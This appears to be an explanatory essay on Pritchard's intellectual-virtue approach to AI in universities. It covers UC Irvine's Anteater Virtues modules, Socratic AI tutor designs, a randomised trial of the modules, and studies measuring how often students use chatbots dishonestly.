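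*PAUSE* also describes a much larger analysis from 2026, covering ten years and 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor, software that adjusts exercises to each student. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on problems AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained. This supports Pritchard's premise that students will let AI do their work, and suggests that they learn less as a result. But the analysis measured attainment rather than character, and a student can forget how to solve an equation without becoming less curious.

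## What does he ask educators to do, and does it work?

If AI lets students skip the reading and arguing that would form their minds, universities need to give them a reason to read and argue anyway. Pritchard proposes that universities make virtuous intellectual character their stated aim and use it to show students why reading, writing, reasoning and discussion matter. In the abstract of *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, he accepts AI as "at most, a tool in the service of this end".

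If the tutor who set the essay on compulsory voting simply bans chatbots, his student learns not to get caught. If he explains that he set it so that she would work out what she thinks, she at least knows what she would lose by having a chatbot write it, though she may still use one. Pritchard thinks this kind of explanation is overdue. In Byrd's interview with him, *In Pursuit of Scholarly Values*, he said that AI threatens people's understanding of what education is for even more than it threatens academic integrity.

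He also told James that all good education builds intellectual character to some degree, but that the humanities, and philosophy in particular, are especially good at it. He offered no evidence for this ranking. A physics student who spends a month tracking down an error in her own experiment presumably also gets plenty of practice in honesty and tenacity.

None of this settles which uses of AI a lecturer should allow, and Pritchard presents that as unfinished work. He told Silva that the challenge will be to show how students with virtuous intellectual character can use AI to enhance their education instead of offloading their learning to it. He said he was working with social scientists to track students' AI use and explore ways of tackling it.

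### The Anteater Virtues

Pritchard's main practical project is the Anteater Virtues, named after UC Irvine's mascot. It teaches four virtues, which he defined for James roughly as follows:

- Curiosity is pursuing feasible inquiries into important matters because one wants to know the truth.
- Integrity is being open and honest with others, and honest with oneself.
- Intellectual humility is being aware that one can be wrong, and so being willing to learn from other people's expertise and experience.
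- Intellectual tenacity is having the "grit" to continue one's inquiries in the face of obstacles.

The definition of curiosity in UC Irvine's *Training Module Syllabus* (2023) does not include the word "feasible", which helps to exclude the hopeless inquiries that too much curiosity can lead to. Only the definition of curiosity mentions truth, but on Pritchard's general account all four virtues depend on valuing truth.

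Integrity is the obvious virtue to appeal to against cheating with AI, but Pritchard's worries go beyond cheating. A student who declares that a chatbot wrote her essay is being honest, but she still misses the practice of writing it. If the chatbot gives better answers than she can, deferring to it might even seem humble. To address this, Shayan Doroudi, an education researcher at Irvine who works with Pritchard, adds intellectual autonomy, which isn't one of the four virtues. He told Weir, in *Learning in the AI Era*, that students shouldn't offload their thinking to AI even when course policies permit it.

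The online modules include videos in which philosophers, scientists, teachers and graduate students explain a virtue and show how it works in their own fields. Students then take quizzes, try thought puzzles and write reflections on where in their lives they could apply the virtue. Instructors have a separate training course of nine videos, each with a short multiple-choice quiz. The philosopher Jason Baehr presents six of them, including three on teaching for virtue, giving students chances to practise it and modelling it. Quizzes can test whether someone knows what humility is but not whether they are humble, so much depends on the reflections and on what instructors do in their own classes.

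Every Irvine student hears about the virtues at orientation. Byrd reports that more than 3,000 had chosen to go further since the launch in 2019. He adds that from 2025, those who finished the full curriculum would graduate with a "virtuous learner" certificate and a note on their transcript. Institutions in Australia, Argentina and the UK have adopted the model, as have several Californian high schools. Students taking Irvine degrees in prison also use it. According to the Program for Leadership and Character's *Centering intellectual character development at UC-Irvine*, the project has been developing free public modules, and versions for advanced students in subjects such as engineering and the physical sciences.

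### Could AI ask the questions?

Other philosophers have been more specific about how AI might serve Pritchard's goal. Naeem (2025), in *Teaching Skills and Intellectual Virtues with Generative AI*, proposes a tutor for primary school children that mostly asks questions. It might ask what a colour is, then how the world would look without any. Later the child asks the questions and the AI answers, guiding her back if she drifts off the subject. Naeem first compares the tutor to Socrates, but then prefers a psychotherapist as the model, because Socrates steered people towards an answer he already had.

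Naeem's tutor would also tell stories, such as one about a spider that invents new kinds of web, to make children care about the virtues. The stories are meant to address motive as well as skill. Naeem describes the design and argues for it, but does not report a trial with children.

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The calculator analogy*, explain why a chatbot needs this kind of redesign when a calculator doesn't. They divide work with a tool into inputs, transformation and outputs. Someone splitting a restaurant bill decides which numbers to add and what to divide by (the input), and interprets the answer (the output). The calculator only does the arithmetic (the transformation). A language model can take over all three stages, and its polished prose makes the result look finished.

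Voinea and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask a student how confident she is in its answer, or give her hints and counter-questions instead of a solution. Teachers would also have to help. The paper cites four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in which calculators did not generally erode mathematical skill, and students gained most when teachers designed lessons around calculators. It also sketches an essay assignment in which students log how AI influenced their choice of angle, check at least one claim, and discuss their reasoning after handing the essay in.

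A tutor could apply these ideas to the voting essay. (This assignment is an illustration, not one Pritchard has proposed.) The student first writes a page in class, without AI, on what she thinks and what would change her mind. She thinks compulsory voting makes governments more legitimate because more people vote. She then writes a full draft at home and gives it to a chatbot, which the tutor has told to ask one question at a time and never to supply arguments or rewrite her sentences.

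The chatbot asks why a vote cast to avoid a fine should make a government more legitimate. She starts to reply that most of these people would have voted anyway, then notices that in that case compulsion would hardly raise turnout. After more reading, she drops the argument from legitimacy. She now argues that politicians have less reason to care about poor people if poor people vote less, and that compulsory voting narrows the gap in turnout. The chatbot asks what evidence would show that politicians respond in this way, but she has to find it herself.

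She hands in the essay with a note explaining what she changed and why she decided one question was irrelevant. The tutor then talks to her for five minutes. If he asks why higher turnout would make a government more legitimate, she can now explain why she no longer believes it would.

In this version, the AI spots weak points but leaves the student to choose her view, look for evidence and decide which objections matter. She practises humility when she gives up her first argument, and tenacity when she goes back to the library. For a later essay, the tutor could have her write objections to her own draft before she gives it to the chatbot, much as Naeem's tutor swaps roles with the child. The chatbot would then be temporary scaffolding, unlike the calculator in Pritchard's extended scaffolding, which is permanent.

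The student could cheat on this assignment by having a second chatbot write the draft, answer the first chatbot's questions and make up the note. The conversation with the tutor would expose some of this, but talking to every student in a class of 60 would take the tutor five hours. The student could also do every step honestly and still care only about the grade.

Some evidence suggests that questions from an AI can affect how people think about their own beliefs. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Baten and Mahjabin (2026) report a randomised experiment with 400 people. They tested a structured conversation in which a language model used Socratic prompts to get people to reflect. They conclude that humility can change, and define it as recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. Pritchard's definition adds a willingness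 to learn from others, and his general account adds a love of truth.

### Did the modules change students?

The best test of Pritchard's own modules is a randomised experiment by Orona, Pritchard and colleagues, *Epistemic virtue in higher education* (2024). The research team had also developed the curriculum. An earlier pilot by Orona and Pritchard, *Inculcating curiosity* (2021), found small positive effects on two measures of curiosity.

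From spring 2021 to spring 2022, instructors at a large public university in southern California offered students extra credit for taking part in the study. The researchers randomly gave half the students the modules on the four virtues, and the other half extra material related to their course. They did this within each course, so a better teacher or an easier subject couldn't explain the result. Of the 806 students who agreed to take part, 424 provided usable data. Many of the rest had left the course or the study, or turned out to be ineligible.

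Before and after the modules, which took about seven weeks, students rated how well various statements described them. The table gives the effect of the modules on the change in their ratings, in standard deviations.

| Virtue | Effect | 95% confidence interval | What the statements were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.39 | Enjoying tasks that need thought |
| Tenacity | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 | Persisting when intellectual work gets hard |
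| Humility | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.26 | Being willing to reconsider one's opinions |
| Integrity | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.18 | Speaking up about other people's dishonesty |

The effects on curiosity and tenacity are small but statistically significant. An effect of 0.2 means that the average student who took the modules improved more than roughly 58% of the other students did. The experiment detected no effect on humility or integrity. The researchers suggest that these two virtues may be harder to shift, that the modules for them may be less well designed, or that students already rated themselves too highly on humility to improve much.

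Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because they rely on students' descriptions of themselves. A student who has spent weeks watching admirable people praise tenacity has reason to rate herself as more tenacious, even if she still gives up just as easily. The curiosity scale also measures whether people enjoy thinking, which isn't quite what Pritchard means by curiosity, since the lawyer in his example might enjoy a hard case without caring who committed the crime.

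The integrity scale is the most relevant to AI, but after the researchers dropped statements that fitted the statistical model badly, the remaining ones were all about confronting other people, such as "If I notice someone intentionally deceiving someone, I will speak." A student could agree with that and still hand in a chatbot's essay, while another who would never cheat might be too shy to challenge anyone else. So the null result is weak evidence about whether the modules make students more honest in their own work.

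Students who took the modules were much more likely than the others to say they had learned what intellectual virtue is, why it matters and how to exercise it (an effect of 0.72 standard deviations). Orona and colleagues found that this learning was associated with growth in all four virtues, which they take as support for the theory behind the modules. But they measured the learning only in the final survey, alongside the virtues, so students who felt enthusiastic that day may have rated themselves highly on both.

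The modules had no significant effect on course grades, though the test was slightly unfair because the other group had been given extra material on the course itself. The result is still a reason for caution about the early findings Byrd reports, which are that students in the programme achieve more academically and perhaps have better mental health. Students who choose extra lessons on intellectual character may well have been more diligent to begin with. The researchers did not follow up with the students, and they recommend doing so and using measures other than self-report. They also finished collecting data before ChatGPT came out, so the experiment can't show whether the modules affect how students use AI.

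### Do students who study the virtues use AI honestly?

In 2025, Pritchard told Silva that his team was studying whether students who had engaged with the project were more likely to value their education and therefore use AI with integrity. He said the indications were "promising", though the work was at an early stage, and he gave no figures. In April 2026, some of his collaborators presented less encouraging numbers in the same conference session as his talk.

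Liu, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, recruited undergraduates from three philosophy courses to take an online course on the intellectual virtues. They collected 507 short answers from 79 students. They did not explicitly tell the students until afterwards that the study was about AI. They checked the answers to four of the seven questions for signs that a student had pasted the question into a chatbot, and searched every answer for hidden formatting that comes with text copied from AI platforms. These checks flagged 27 answers from 18 students.

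Two researchers then read a random sample of 77 answers and agreed that 27 had probably come from AI. The abstract gives this as 23%, but 27 out of 77 is 35%. The 23% matches the share of students with flagged answers, 18 out of 79, so it may be a copying error. Combining the two methods, Liu and colleagues conclude that 28 out of 77 students, or 36%, had a chatbot answer at least one question. They don't explain why the total is 77 students when 79 submitted answers, but using 79 would barely change the percentage.

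They call 36% an underestimate because the two readers saw only 15% of the answers. That is likely, since the readers suspected AI use in about a third of their sample, while the automatic checks flagged only about 5% of all answers. But people can also mistake a student's stiff prose for a chatbot's, and the readers had no way to confirm their suspicions. The evidence is strongest for the 18 students whose answers contained the telltale signs.

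The preprint *Artificial Integrity* (2026) gives higher figures. It describes a preregistered study (one whose plans are recorded in advance) of 81 undergraduates at an American research university. Between 41% and 70% of them used AI in ways the researchers found concerning, depending on which signals counted as evidence.

The preprint seems to come from the same group. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues cite 2026 work led by Rismanchian as finding "widespread concerning AI usage" among undergraduates, a phrase that closely matches the preprint's subtitle. Since one study had 79 students and the other had 81, the two may largely describe the same people, and it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmation.

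*Artificial Integrity* also warns against relying on what students say about their AI use or their intellectual virtue. This counts against the earlier experiment on the modules, which measured the virtues through students' self-reports.

These students used chatbots to answer questions about intellectual virtue, but that doesn't show that teaching the virtues doesn't work. Liu and colleagues measured what students did during the course, not how they behaved after finishing it, and they report no comparison group. If 36% of these students used AI improperly, the course might be doing a lot of good if the figure for similar students in an ordinary course were 60%, or harm if it were 20%. The abstract doesn't give enough information to tell, and Pritchard's "promising" indications would need the same kind of comparison.

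The results reveal a problem with the format. A student who has a chatbot write her reflection on tenacity gets no practice in tenacity, for the reasons Pritchard gives in his decay argument. Online modules with written exercises are easy to complete this way, and a certificate gives students another reason to use a chatbot. Teachers could move the reflections into class discussion, but the modules would then be harder to offer to thousands of students.

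To find out whether the modules change later conduct, researchers would have to assign them at random and, after the modules ended, compare how both groups used AI in other courses, including in unsupervised work. Rismanchian and colleagues, who carried out the large study of an adaptive maths tutor discussed above, also examined university placement tests. After ChatGPT's release, students taking these tests unsupervised began to answer word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, faster relative to graph problems. The gap reached about 12% over eleven quarters. No such gap appeared in supervised tests. Supervision can evidently stop students from using AI, but a student who is honest only when watched doesn't have the virtue of integrity.

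Pritchard and Doroudi have funding for their own trial. The John Templeton Foundation's *Announcing $8M in New Projects to Cultivate Character in the Digital Age* lists a $470,442 grant for their project on intellectual character and AI. They plan to observe how young people use AI, develop exercises in which AI helps to foster the virtues, and test those exercises in a randomised trial. Doroudi told Weir that they want students to display the virtues "when using AI and beyond", so the trial will need to follow students after the exercises end.
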